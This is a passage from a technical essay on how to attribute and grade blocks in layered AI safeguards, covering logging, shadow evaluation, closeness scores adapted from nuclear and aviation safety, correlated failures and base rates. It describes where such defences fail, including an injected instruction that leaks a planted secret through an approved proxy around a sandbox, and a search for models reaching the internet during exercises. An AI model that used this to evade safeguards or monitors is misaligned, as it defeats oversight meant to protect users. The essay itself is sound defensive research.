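- **674 change** if the gateway provisionally allows all the routed inputs. A later check, which isn't one of the four documented tiers, blocks 6,767 of them again. That leaves 686 released, including the 12 that the gateway had released before.

The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, for the same stage on the same prompts, yet all the figures are correct. The fallback figure is the relevant one for an operator worried about an outage, and the 674 is relevant to one who wants to save money by removing the arbitrator and allowing its traffic. Saying that an attack would have got through without the layer has no definite meaning until someone specifies what replaces the layer.

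### The most that a routed stage can change

The study also gives a general limit. Let $B$ be the set of inputs that reach the stage, and let $r_0(x) = 1$ if the system would release input $x$ after a benign verdict. The inputs whose outcome depends on the verdict are

$$A = \{x \in B : r_0(x) = 1\}$$

The system blocks every input outside $A$ whichever verdict the stage gives, so replacing the stage's verdicts with any others changes at most $|A|$ decisions.

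A similar limit applies to improvement. Compare the stage with a constant answer of "malicious", which blocks everything in $B$. The only way to do better is to release harmless inputs. If $A_{\text{ben}}$ is the set of harmless inputs in $A$, and $\pi$ is the fraction of $B$ that is malicious, then

$$\text{extra correct decisions} \;\le\; |A_{\text{ben}}| \;\le\; (1-\pi)\,|B|$$

For BARBICAN, $|B|$ is 7,453 and $\pi$ is 0.9682, so the right-hand side is about 237, but $|A|$ is 152. Because $|A_{\text{ben}}|$ is zero, a component that always outputs "malicious" would have made as many correct decisions in that position as a perfect classifier.

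(The limit assumes that the release rule depends only on whether the verdict is malicious or benign, that the stage has no effect on inputs outside $B$, and that the gateway's handling of one input does not affect the next. BARBICAN has one rule that breaks the last assumption, but it changed at most one decision in the runs on the arbitrator.)

Two further experiments support this. A tokenization fault had made the arbitrator worse than chance at separating attacks from harmless inputs. Correcting the fault made it a useful classifier, but the gateway then caught 41 fewer attacks. The corrected arbitrator labelled more inputs benign, and the only inputs the gateway would release because of that label were attacks.

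Next, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier. It correctly classified 202 of the routed inputs as harmless, but the gateway released none of them. The replacement changed only 16 decisions, compared with 1,015 when they put the same classifier in the semantic layer, which decides where inputs go.

The BARBICAN result may not carry over to other systems, because it comes from a single research gateway and the project's own generator wrote about four fifths of the benchmark. In a simulated cascade of public classifiers, the second stage received a nearly even mix of attacks and harmless inputs, and it could release 1,231 harmless ones by judging them benign. The second stage was useful there, making 519 more correct decisions than the better of always blocking and always allowing. Anthropic's routed system for Sonnet 4.5 is probably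 closer to this cascade. It refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges that its probe escalated, so its default after escalation is clearly not to block.

Another research defence, SafeHarness, has a clearer version of BARBICAN's problem. It sends an input to a language model only if a text pattern matches, and flags the input if either check is positive. The pattern has always matched by the time the language model runs, so the model's result can never change the flag.

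Published evaluations rarely give enough information to detect this. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed evaluations of 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen measured how much the parts of a defence contributed by removing or isolating them, but none tried replacing a stage with a constant answer, none reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was attacks, and only one fully explained what happened to a stage's inputs when that stage was removed.

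### What the log has to hold

A log that supports attribution needs every layer's score and verdict, and, separately, the rule that enforced the block. For one of BARBICAN's 1,330 default blocks, the important lines would look roughly like this (the scores are invented):

```
request=d20b   settings=v14
semantic_layer    0.58   review band 0.40-0.75   sent to arbitrator
arbitrator        0.22 / 0.50   benign
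release_rule      not satisfied
enforced_by       default for unresolved inputs   BLOCK
```

Without the "enforced_by" line, an analyst would probably credit the arbitrator because it ran last. Some commercial products already separate the two kinds of information. The web firewall from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has one log field for the rule that ended a request and another for rules that matched without ending it. AWS does not guarantee delivery of those logs, however, so a missing record does not prove that nothing happened.

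The names in the log also have to match the components that make decisions. BARBICAN's documentation describes four tiers, but its traces showed other components, including a memory of 118 known attack patterns that blocked 2,132 inputs outright. A log with one column for each documented tier would have had no column for those blocks. The researchers ended up recording 51 fields per prompt.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found a similar labelling problem in their tests of a coding agent. Their sandbox restricts which files and network connections the agent's tools can use, but the software around the agent also checks some actions before they reach the sandbox. A refusal labelled "sandbox" could come from either the sandbox or these earlier checks. An analyst would need separate labels to tell whether the sandbox itself was working.

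Singh and Srinivasa also warn that a log can record a block even though the harmful effect occurred, so they planted fake secrets and checked what arrived at the receiving server. In one set-up, the sandbox had no network access, and a program outside it sent approved requests on the agent's behalf. An injected instruction added a secret to an upload, and the program delivered it because the destination was on the approved list. A record of the sandbox's activity would not have shown the leak, because the request never went through the sandbox.

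An attacker sees the same failure whether the model refuses or the surrounding agent software blocks the attack. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates the two by recording everything that passes between the agent software and the model, at a point that neither the agent nor the attacker controls. Han then classifies each attack as refused by the model, started and then abandoned by the model, intercepted by the agent software, or successful. This identifies only the first layer to block an attack, because the agent software's defences go untested when the model refuses.

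Finally, each record needs the settings version for the whole pipeline, because a change to one layer can shift credit to or from another. An earlier version of BARBICAN's pattern memory contained entries from the benchmark. With that memory, the arbitrator's verdict could change 4,735 outcomes. After the developers cleaned the memory, the same arbitrator's verdict could change 147.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that credits each decision, whether to allow or to block, to the layer that settled it. The last layer settled 3.1% of decisions when the first layer was a trained classifier, and 31.0% when hand-written rules replaced the classifier. An operator who made that switch would see the last layer's share of decisions rise tenfold with no change in the attacks.

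### Shadow evaluation

Shadow evaluation runs the remaining layers on attempts that an earlier layer has already blocked, which can supply verdicts that even complete logs would otherwise lack. If the input classifier blocks a jailbreak and the output classifier would have blocked it too, the log can then show that both layers were able to stop it. These paired verdicts can also help show how often layers fail together and estimate how many attacks both missed.

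Some products can report what they detect without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode", in which a guardrail reports what it found but takes no action. A separate tool, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, returns a score from 0 to 1 for each check and leaves the decision to the customer's software. An operator could run either one on a request that another layer has blocked, to see whether it also detects a problem.

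The extra compute required depends mostly on which traffic the operator wants to examine. Refusals made up only 0.05% of traffic in Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4.5, so running even a compute-heavy classifier again on every one would add very little. Examining everything that the first layer passed would add far more. Cunningham and colleagues put the compute needed to run their exchange classifier on all traffic at 150% of the first-generation system's, against 3.5% for the routed production system. An operator who ran the heavier classifier on everything just to complete the log would lose most of the compute savings from routing.

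Sampling takes much less compute. The probe in that trial escalated only 5.5% of traffic, so also sending a random 1% of the rest to the second classifier would increase that classifier's workload by about a sixth.

Testing some layers takes more than a copy of the prompt. An output classifier reads replies, so if the input classifier blocked the request, the main model must first write a reply, which carries the same risks as replaying any blocked request. A permission check evaluates an attempted action, which may depend on ten earlier steps, so the operator has to continue the whole task in an isolated copy of the system.

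Shadow evaluation need not delay the reply, since the operator can send the refusal first and run the other layers afterwards. But the results then arrive later than the block, perhaps by hours if the operator waits for a quiet period to run those layers. An attack that triggers many blocks also creates more shadow work, so operators who cap the budget will examine a smaller fraction of blocks when they most want to know what is happening.

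Shadow evaluation means keeping the text of blocked requests for longer and passing it to more systems. Many of those requests are harmless, so this also reduces the privacy of people who did nothing wrong. An operator could keep only the scores and delete the text, but could not then test old attempts against a new classifier.

*Sampled shadow evaluation* reduces all these costs by examining only a random fraction of blocks. Suppose an input classifier makes 5,000 blocks in a week and the operator examines 500 of them at random. If later layers would have stopped 400 of the 500, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of

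$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

so the true figure for the week is probably between about 76% and 84%. This is precise enough to notice if backup coverage drops from 80% to 60%, but it doesn't show which of the 4,500 unexamined blocks had a backup.

The calculation also treats the blocks as independent. If one script sent 2,000 of the 5,000, its copies will mostly have the same outcome, and the real uncertainty is larger than calculated. To account for this in their benchmark, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş sorted the 25,000 prompts into 21,807 groups of near-copies and calculated their margins of error from the groups.

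Uniform sampling yields too few examples of rare attacks. If a technique appears in 20 blocks a week, a one-in-ten sample would include about two of them. The operator can instead examine every block of an unfamiliar kind and a small fraction of the routine ones, provided that the log records the sampling rate for each. An analyst can then weight the examined blocks, counting a routine block sampled at one in 50 as 50 blocks and an unfamiliar one as one.

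## How close a blocked attempt came to harm

The third premise is that an attempt came closer to harm the fewer layers it had left to pass. Counting the remaining layers is the easiest way to apply this premise, but a count treats a crude text filter and a strict permission check as equal obstacles. Chemical engineers, air-safety investigators and nuclear regulators have all tried to improve on a count when grading events that harmed nobody.

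### Demands on safety systems

Process safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) describes four tiers of indicators, which correspond to those in API RP 754, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice. Tiers 1 and 2 cover events that had consequences, with the worst in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers near misses, including events that challenged the layers of protection but were not serious enough for Tier 1 or 2. Tier 4 covers how well a company maintains its defences.

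One kind of Tier 3 event is a *demand on a safety system*, when conditions get bad enough that a safety device has to act. For example, a relief valve opens, or an automatic interlock cuts the feed to a reactor because the pressure is too high. A demand counts whether the device works or fails, as long as the consequences stay below the Tier 2 threshold. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS counts only demands that come from a valid signal.

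In an AI system, the counterpart of a demand is a real attack that reaches a given layer. The number of blocks at the last layer is only a rough guide to the number of demands on it, because a classifier can block harmless requests and let real attacks through.

Tier 3 also includes some conditions that never set off a safety device, such as a pressure that leaves its normal operating range but stays within the safe limit. The equivalent in block telemetry is an attempt that passed with a score just under the threshold, like the probe reading of 0.71 against a threshold of 0.75 in the earlier log example. An operator can count these attempts only if the log keeps their scores.

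A count of demands is hard to interpret without an expected rate to compare it with. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires operators to compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. Suppose engineers expected a shutdown system to face one demand every ten years and designed it with a 1% chance of failing on each. They accepted one failure every 1,000 years on average. If demands actually come twice a year, they should expect one failure every 50 years, even if the system has worked every time so far.

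An AI operator could make the same comparison. Suppose it assumed in its risk assessment that 20 attacks a month would reach the output classifier, which misses 5% of them. It would then expect one successful attack a month. If 200 attacks a month arrive instead, it should expect about ten, even though the classifier's miss rate hasn't changed. The comparison only works if somebody wrote the assumption down before deployment, as companies would have to do in the national security cases that Ortega proposes.

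CCPS considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to each facility to compare between companies. This concern applies at least as strongly to AI systems, whose first layers can have quite different jobs. Under CCPS's rules, when an inspection finds that a pressure vessel's wall is too thin, the company records one event for the vessel, however many measurements fell short. An AI operator could likewise record one event for a script that sends the same jailbreak 10,000 times.

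### Barriers weighted by expert opinion

In British aviation, an airprox is a situation in which a pilot or controller believes aircraft came close enough to compromise safety. The UK Airprox Board reviews reports of airproxes and grades nine barriers that could have prevented a collision. The barriers include controllers' awareness of the aircraft, electronic warning systems, and pilots looking out for other aircraft (see-and-avoid).

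In the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment*, each of nine barriers has a weight, which is its share of the protection that all nine would give if they were available and worked perfectly. See-and-avoid has a weight of 5% in controlled airspace and 20% in Class G airspace, which is uncontrolled. For each airprox, the Board judges whether each barrier was available and how well it worked. Since 2017 it has distinguished barriers that were absent from those that were present but unused. A good block log similarly shows whether a layer never ran or ran and approved the request.

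The weights came from a group of experienced pilots and controllers, and the Board stresses that they are "not mathematically determined". An AI operator with no measurements could likewise begin by asking its security staff how much each layer contributes, which would at least be better than weighting every layer equally.

But the weights depend only on the type of airspace, and how well a barrier works also depends on what is approaching the aircraft. The UK Airprox Board's *Analysis of Airprox in UK Airspace* for 2024 includes 16 drone encounters that the Board could evaluate fully. In 15 of them, the pilot of the crewed aircraft never knew the drone was there. See-and-avoid therefore gave almost no protection in these encounters, even though its weight would be the same for any encounter in that type of airspace.

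The Board assessed 298 airprox in 2024, of which 208 were between crewed aircraft and 90 involved drones or other objects. It judged that 120 of the 298 carried a risk of collision. The five weakest barriers were controllers' awareness, pilots' awareness, pilots' planning and execution in flight, electronic warning systems, and see-and-avoid.

Some of these barriers depend on each other. The Board expects that compatible electronic equipment in every aircraft would improve the warning systems, pilots' awareness and, by extension, see-and-avoid. Incompatible equipment can therefore weaken three barriers at once, a link that nine separate weights don't show.

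### The probability of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades events with a calculation. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the method to a 1978 review of an early study of reactor risk. The reviewers wanted analysts to study possible accident sequences as they appeared in operating plants. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

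For an event such as a loss of outside power, the programme's analysts calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the probability that the reactor core ends up damaged, given that event and any equipment failures that came with it. If the only problem was broken equipment, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. According to the programme's web page, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is normally a precursor if the probability reaches one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000 and a significant precursor at one in 1,000.

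To calculate the probability, analysts use an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. They need a failure probability for every branch. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme estimated these probabilities for its early analyses from the failures observed at plants and the approximate number of times that tests and real events had required each system to operate.

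NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a reactor at the South Texas Project that lost its outside power in July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The analysts put the probability of core damage at four in a million, which made the event a precursor. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March had a higher probability, six in a million, but did not count because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on where the regulator sets the threshold, even when the probability is calculated.

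Most reported events fall below the precursor threshold. Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the initial screening removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth. Since 1988 the threshold has excluded ordinary reactor shutdowns in which the plant lost no safety equipment. The nearest equivalent to such a shutdown in an AI system is an old jailbreak that the input classifier stops as usual.

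The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried roughly 67 times as much risk as each of the others. A count alone would not show this difference, so the NRC publishes both a count of precursors and an index of total risk.

### A closeness score for blocks

The same idea works for a gated cascade. Suppose that layer $k$ out of $n$ blocks an attack. The *closeness score* of that block is the probability that every later layer would have missed the attack:

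$$c_k = \prod_{j=k+1}^{n} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the conditional miss rate of layer $j$. It is the fraction that layer $j$ would miss among attacks that layer $k$ caught and that would have got past any layers between the two. If no layers follow layer $k$, the score is 1.

Take an invented system of three layers with miss rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and assume for now that each layer misses the same fraction of attacks whatever the other layers do. If 1,000 attacks arrive, the expected results are:

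| Outcome | Attacks | Closeness score of each block |
|---|---|---|
| First layer blocks | 950 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 |
| Second layer blocks | 45 | 0.20 |
| Last layer blocks | 4 | 1 |
| Attack gets through | 1 | – |

One last-layer block counts as much as five second-layer blocks or 50 first-layer blocks. The table's scores add up to 19 + 9 + 4 = 32. If the last layer made 12 blocks the next week and nothing else changed, the number of blocks would rise by less than 1%, but the total score would rise by 25%, to 40.

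A score of 1 means that no defence was left, but the attack could still have failed. In the email contest that Microsoft helped organise, about 12% of flagged emails would have fully succeeded without the flag. If 12% of attacks work on an undefended system, an operator can multiply every score by 0.12, which gives a last-layer block 0.12 and a first-layer block 0.0024.

The NRC's calculation differs in that it included the chance of the South Texas generators failing, even though they started. Following that method exactly would mean also multiplying by the miss rate of the layer that blocked the attempt. The scores in the example would then become 0.001, 0.02 and 0.2.

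The choice matters most when the last layer is very reliable. Suppose the last layer is a permission check that fails once in 10,000 attempts. The closeness score for one of its blocks is 1, because no other layer remained, but the strict version gives 0.0001, because the check was almost certain to work. The closeness score is better for finding out how much depends on a single layer, and the strict version for estimating how often similar attacks will succeed.

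The NRC's calculation for broken equipment also has a counterpart, which covers hazards that leave no blocks in the log. Suppose 2,000 attacks arrive at the three-layer system during an outage, and a layer that is down lets everything through:

| Layers out of action | Expected successes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | – |
| Last layer | 10 | 8 |
| Second layer | 20 | 18 |
| Second and last layers | 100 | 98 |

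Losing both layers together adds 98 successes, far more than the 26 from losing each one separately. NRC analysts look for such overlaps in plant records. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant closed a valve on one cooling system while its twin was out for maintenance, leaving the plant without either for four minutes. In the NRC report, inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance.

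Premise 3 can fail because miss rates differ between attacks. If they were the same for every attack, the premise would be true, because each additional layer in the way can only lower the score. But if only the input classifier can recognise a plain request for a harmful answer in code words, a block at the first layer has a score of 1. A clumsy attempt to steal a file could get past two classifiers, but if the permission check would always stop it, a block by the second classifier has a score near 0.

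A small share of unusual attacks can greatly change the average score. Suppose 10% of the attacks that the first layer blocks are of a kind that later layers would always miss, and later layers would miss 2% of the rest. The average score of a first-layer block is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, nearly six times the 0.02 in the first table. Operators should therefore estimate scores separately for each kind of attack when they have enough data.

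### When two layers miss the same attacks

The examples so far have mostly assumed that layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two layers both miss an attack when they check the same input:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The two miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each $s_i$ is the standard deviation of a layer's results, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. The correlation between the layers' misses, $\rho$, is 0 if the layers fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same attacks. With both miss rates at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.5, each $s_i$ is 0.3, and the probability that both layers miss an attack is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055. Multiplying the miss rates would give 0.01, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

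For 1,000 attacks on a gated cascade, the correlation has these effects:

| | Independent layers | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer blocks | 900 | 900 |
| Second layer blocks | 90 | 45 |
| Attacks get through | 10 | 55 |
| Second layer's miss rate on attacks the first layer caught | 10% | 5% |
| Second layer's miss rate on attacks the first layer missed | 10% | 55% |

The correlated system makes half as many late blocks as the independent one but lets through more than five times as many attacks. Someone comparing the two logs would probably conclude that the correlated system was safer. The total closeness score is misleading in the same way. It is 900 × 0.10 + 90 = 180 for the independent system and 900 × 0.05 + 45 = 90 for the correlated one. The score includes only blocked attempts, so it leaves out the additional attacks that succeed when the layers' failures are correlated.

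The last two rows of the table show why the second layer's miss rate has to be conditional on the first layer having blocked the attack. With a correlation of 0.5, a first-layer block has a closeness score of 0.05, because the second layer would usually recognise an attack that the first recognised. An operator can measure this score by shadow evaluation, which means running the second layer on attacks the first has blocked. Testing the second layer only on attacks that got past the first would give 0.55, which is 11 times too high as a closeness score but still useful as a measure of how well the second layer works as a backup.

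The correlation between two layers' misses can also look moderate when the overlap is complete. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46. At that value, the second layer misses everything the first one misses, so it adds no protection.

### Seven safeguards, separately and together

People who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume that different kinds will fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards. Two were simple text filters, one for improbable text and the other for odd tokens. The third was a guard model, a classifier with about 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the reply. Two more were probes at different depths of the main model. The sixth was a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the seventh ran slightly altered copies of each prompt and took a majority vote.

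The safeguards protected two open models released in 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, which are very small and old by 2026 standards. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main test model because it is easy to attack, and a layer that never fails can't show which layers fail together. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

They argue that the word "diversity" covers three different quantities, none of which can stand in for the others:

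- **Shared weak requests:** attackers work on each safeguard separately, and the researchers check whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Shared failures on one prompt:** both safeguards receive the identical prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for two layers.
- **Success against the whole stack:** attackers work on all the safeguards together, as they would on a deployed system.

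For shared weak requests, the study found no pair that clearly failed together more often than two independent runs of the same attack on Vicuna without any safeguard. Those runs had an average correlation of 0.62, based on three estimates that differed by up to 0.094. Correlations for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five of all 21 pairs exceeded 0.62, the largest by 0.026.

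The safeguards did not necessarily fail independently, since some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difference removed 71% of the average correlation among those 15 pairs, which gives someone choosing between safeguards a reason not to blame a particular pairing. The cause matters less to an operator estimating how close an attempt came to harm, because an easy request can get past two quite different layers for the same reason.

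Given the same 800 attack prompts against Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786, the deeper probe blocked 30, and the shallower probe and the filter for improbable text blocked none. The failures of those last two had a correlation of exactly 1 because both let every prompt through, not because they shared a blind spot.

On Llama-2, the deeper probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but prevented very little harm, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. The results were almost the same as with no safeguard (the correlation was 0.965). A count of blocks would therefore overstate how much harm the layer prevented.

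Predictions from tests of single layers underestimated how many attacks would get through the combined safeguards. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks on Vicuna. Counting the requests that had beaten every one of the six in separate tests gave a prediction of 47%. Multiplying the six individual success rates would have given about 14%, partly because each rate already includes Vicuna's own refusals, which would then be counted six times. On Llama-2, the same six safeguards let through about 6% of attacks, compared with a prediction of about 1%.

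Adding the guard model cut the attack success rate for Vicuna to 2%. More than half of attacks succeeded without the guard, so its blocks were very close to harm by the closeness score. This could not be inferred from the guard's position as the fifth of seven safeguards.

The safeguards also affected each other. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard refused when it ran alone. A product of individual miss rates can't represent such interactions, so an operator should check the estimated scores against tests of the assembled system.

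The guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts by one method and 19% by another, even though the second method tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. One of the text filters blocked every prompt from a third, older kind of attack and none from the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that any such figure is specific to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model. Nuclear engineers can reuse a generator's failure rate because the generator faces similar demands each year, but an attacker can choose demands that target the weakest layer.

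Besides using old models, the study covers only single-message jailbreaks, and an automated grader decided most of the outcomes. When a human annotator relabelled the difficult cases, the result for pairs stayed the same. A second attack method also gave the same result on Vicuna. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between runs, too much for a useful comparison.

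Well-defended systems would be even harder to measure this way. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newer design, and one failure isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how safeguards ranked attempts, which doesn't require both safeguards to fail. They found a smaller overlap between a probe and a classifier, which suggests that which safeguards are paired may matter more in current systems than in the tests on Vicuna.

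Shadow evaluation can supply rough scores, though not ones as small as the NRC's. If an operator runs the later layers on 500 independent first-layer blocks and those layers catch all 500, the average score is probably below 3/500, or 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million blocks with no misses.

Given this uncertainty, wide bands are more appropriate than exact scores. The NRC sorts inspection findings into four colours, with boundaries at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. An AI operator could use tenfold steps too, with boundaries at 0.01 and 0.1. The operator would still need to check these bands regularly against new attacks. For example, an early block that depends almost entirely on a guard model for backup could score roughly 0.03 against the first attack in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study and 0.19 against the second, which would put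 it in two different bands.

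## How many blocks are real attacks, and how many attacks are never seen

The fourth premise is that enough blocks are real attacks for the counts to be informative. If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests.

### The base-rate argument

The standard version of this argument concerns intrusion detection, the automatic search of computer records for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is forgetting how rare the disease is when judging a positive result.

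For a filter with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and traffic in which a fraction $b$ of requests are attacks, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Axelsson applied this to an imaginary office network with two break-ins among 100,000 events a day. If the detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% would still be real. But with a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every break-in. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times higher than Axelsson's target. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that the problem remained and that people still had no clear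 idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

A hypothetical AI service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. Its first layer has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are real attacks, is 0.9%. Perfect recall would raise that only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.3%. For half the flagged requests to be real attacks, the layer could wrongly flag only about nine of every million harmless requests.

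The same layer would have a precision of 99.9% on a benchmark in which half the prompts are attacks, like the one for the BARBICAN gateway. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing about precision in service from precision on a benchmark. A false-positive rate carries over better, but only if the harmless test prompts resemble what customers send. Axelsson questioned whether the simulated background traffic in the largest evaluation of intrusion detectors at the time was realistic.

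Some events are much rarer than one in 100,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which a model had reached the open internet during an exercise. The search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. A single detector with one false alarm per million transcripts would have produced about 480 false alarms alongside those four cases.

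### The same late count in two designs

Adding a second layer to the invented service gives very different results depending on how the operator connects it:

| | Gated | Routed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reach the second layer | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless requests that reach it | about 9.99 million | about 10,000 |
| Second layer's recall | 80% | 90% |
| Second layer's false-positive rate | 0.01% | 1% |
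| Attacks it blocks | 8 | 81 |
| Harmless requests it blocks | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision of its blocks | 0.8% | 45% |
| Attacks that get through the whole system | 2 | 19 |

The routed layer's false-positive rate is 100 times higher than the gated layer's. Its precision is still more than 50 times higher, because about one in 112 of the requests it receives is an attack, compared with one in a million for the gated layer. The gated system stops more attacks, but it also blocks about 11,000 harmless requests a day across both layers, compared with about 100 for the routed system.

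Suppose attackers then find a new wording that cuts the first layer's recall from 90% to 50%, while the second layer works as well as before. In the gated system, 50 attacks now reach the second layer, which blocks 40 of them, up from 8. Real late catches have risen fivefold, but the second layer's total has risen only from about 1,008 blocks to 1,040. That 3% increase is about the size of the random variation to expect from one day to the next.

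In the routed system, the first layer flags only 50 attacks and the second confirms 45. The second layer's total falls from 181 to 145, while the number of successful attacks rises from 19 to 55. An operator watching for a rise in late blocks would probably notice nothing in the gated system and would take the drop in the routed system as good news.

So premise 4 fails for raw late counts in this gated system. It holds reasonably well in the routed system, but the count there can move in the opposite direction to the danger.

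### Turning blocks into a count of attacks

The most direct correction is to have someone judge whether each block in a random sample was a real attack. The reviewer needs at least a third label for blocks that follow a company's policy but aren't evidence of an attacker, such as those within Anthropic's safety margin.

In the gated example, a sample of 200 from one day's 1,008 blocks would contain one or two attacks on average. If reviewers found two, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.1% to 3.6% of blocks, or about one to 36 attacks that day. A week's sample is much more useful: if reviewers labelled 1,400 of about 7,050 blocks and found 11 attacks, the estimate would be 55 for the week, with an interval of about 28 to 99. After the attackers changed their wording, the same amount of labelling would find about 54 attacks instead of 11, clearly showing a change that was invisible in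 the raw total.

The people or models that do the labelling also make mistakes, and the base-rate problem applies to them too. A labeller who wrongly calls 1% of harmless blocks attacks would add ten false attacks to the gated layer's eight real ones. If the operator knows the labeller's recall $r_L$ and false-positive rate $f_L$ from test cases, it can correct for this:

$$\text{true share of attacks} = \frac{\text{labelled share} - f_L}{r_L - f_L}$$

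With a recall of 95%, the labeller would mark an average of about 17.6 of the 1,008 blocks as attacks, or 1.75%. The formula gives (1.75% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), or about 0.8%, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on $f_L$. If the labeller's real error rate were 0.5% and the operator assumed 1%, the estimate would be less than half the true value.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At another, invideo AI, one in four flag cases led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a company may need more than one flag to ban a customer, and fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags.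 OpenAI also estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Someone tracking only the number of flags could therefore conclude that abuse had fallen by nearly half when only the classifier had changed.

**Counting accounts instead of requests** can help even more than labelling. Axelsson called this choice the unit of analysis and left it mostly to future work. Suppose the invented service has a million ordinary accounts that send ten requests a day each, and that five attackers send 20 attacks each. The first layer's 10,000 false flags are spread thinly over the ordinary accounts. If false flags fall at random, the chance that an ordinary account gets three or more in a day is

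$$\binom{10}{3} \times 0.001^3 \approx 0.00000012$$

That is about one harmless account every eight days, while all five attackers would almost certainly pass three flags every day. The accounts that pass three flags in a day could therefore be almost all attackers, even if 99% of the layer's individual flags are false alarms.

False flags don't occur at random, though. A security researcher or a toxicology teacher can set off the same classifier all day, so the real list would contain more harmless accounts than the calculation suggests. An attacker can also spread the work over many accounts, so investigators group accounts into campaigns when they can show that the same people are behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports its cases as operations and labels some of the actors behind them as numbered "Generative Threat Groups". Counting campaigns takes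 longer than counting requests because somebody has to find the connections between accounts first.

The operator also has to remove its own tests from its counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's review of traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for biology. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, together about 95% of the total. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had a harmful use.

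That share would be much lower on a public service, where few users are testers. But red-teamers try to get past the early layers, so their attempts would tend to inflate the counts of attacks stopped at late layers, which the early-warning proposal relies on. Tagging test accounts in advance is easier than identifying them afterwards.

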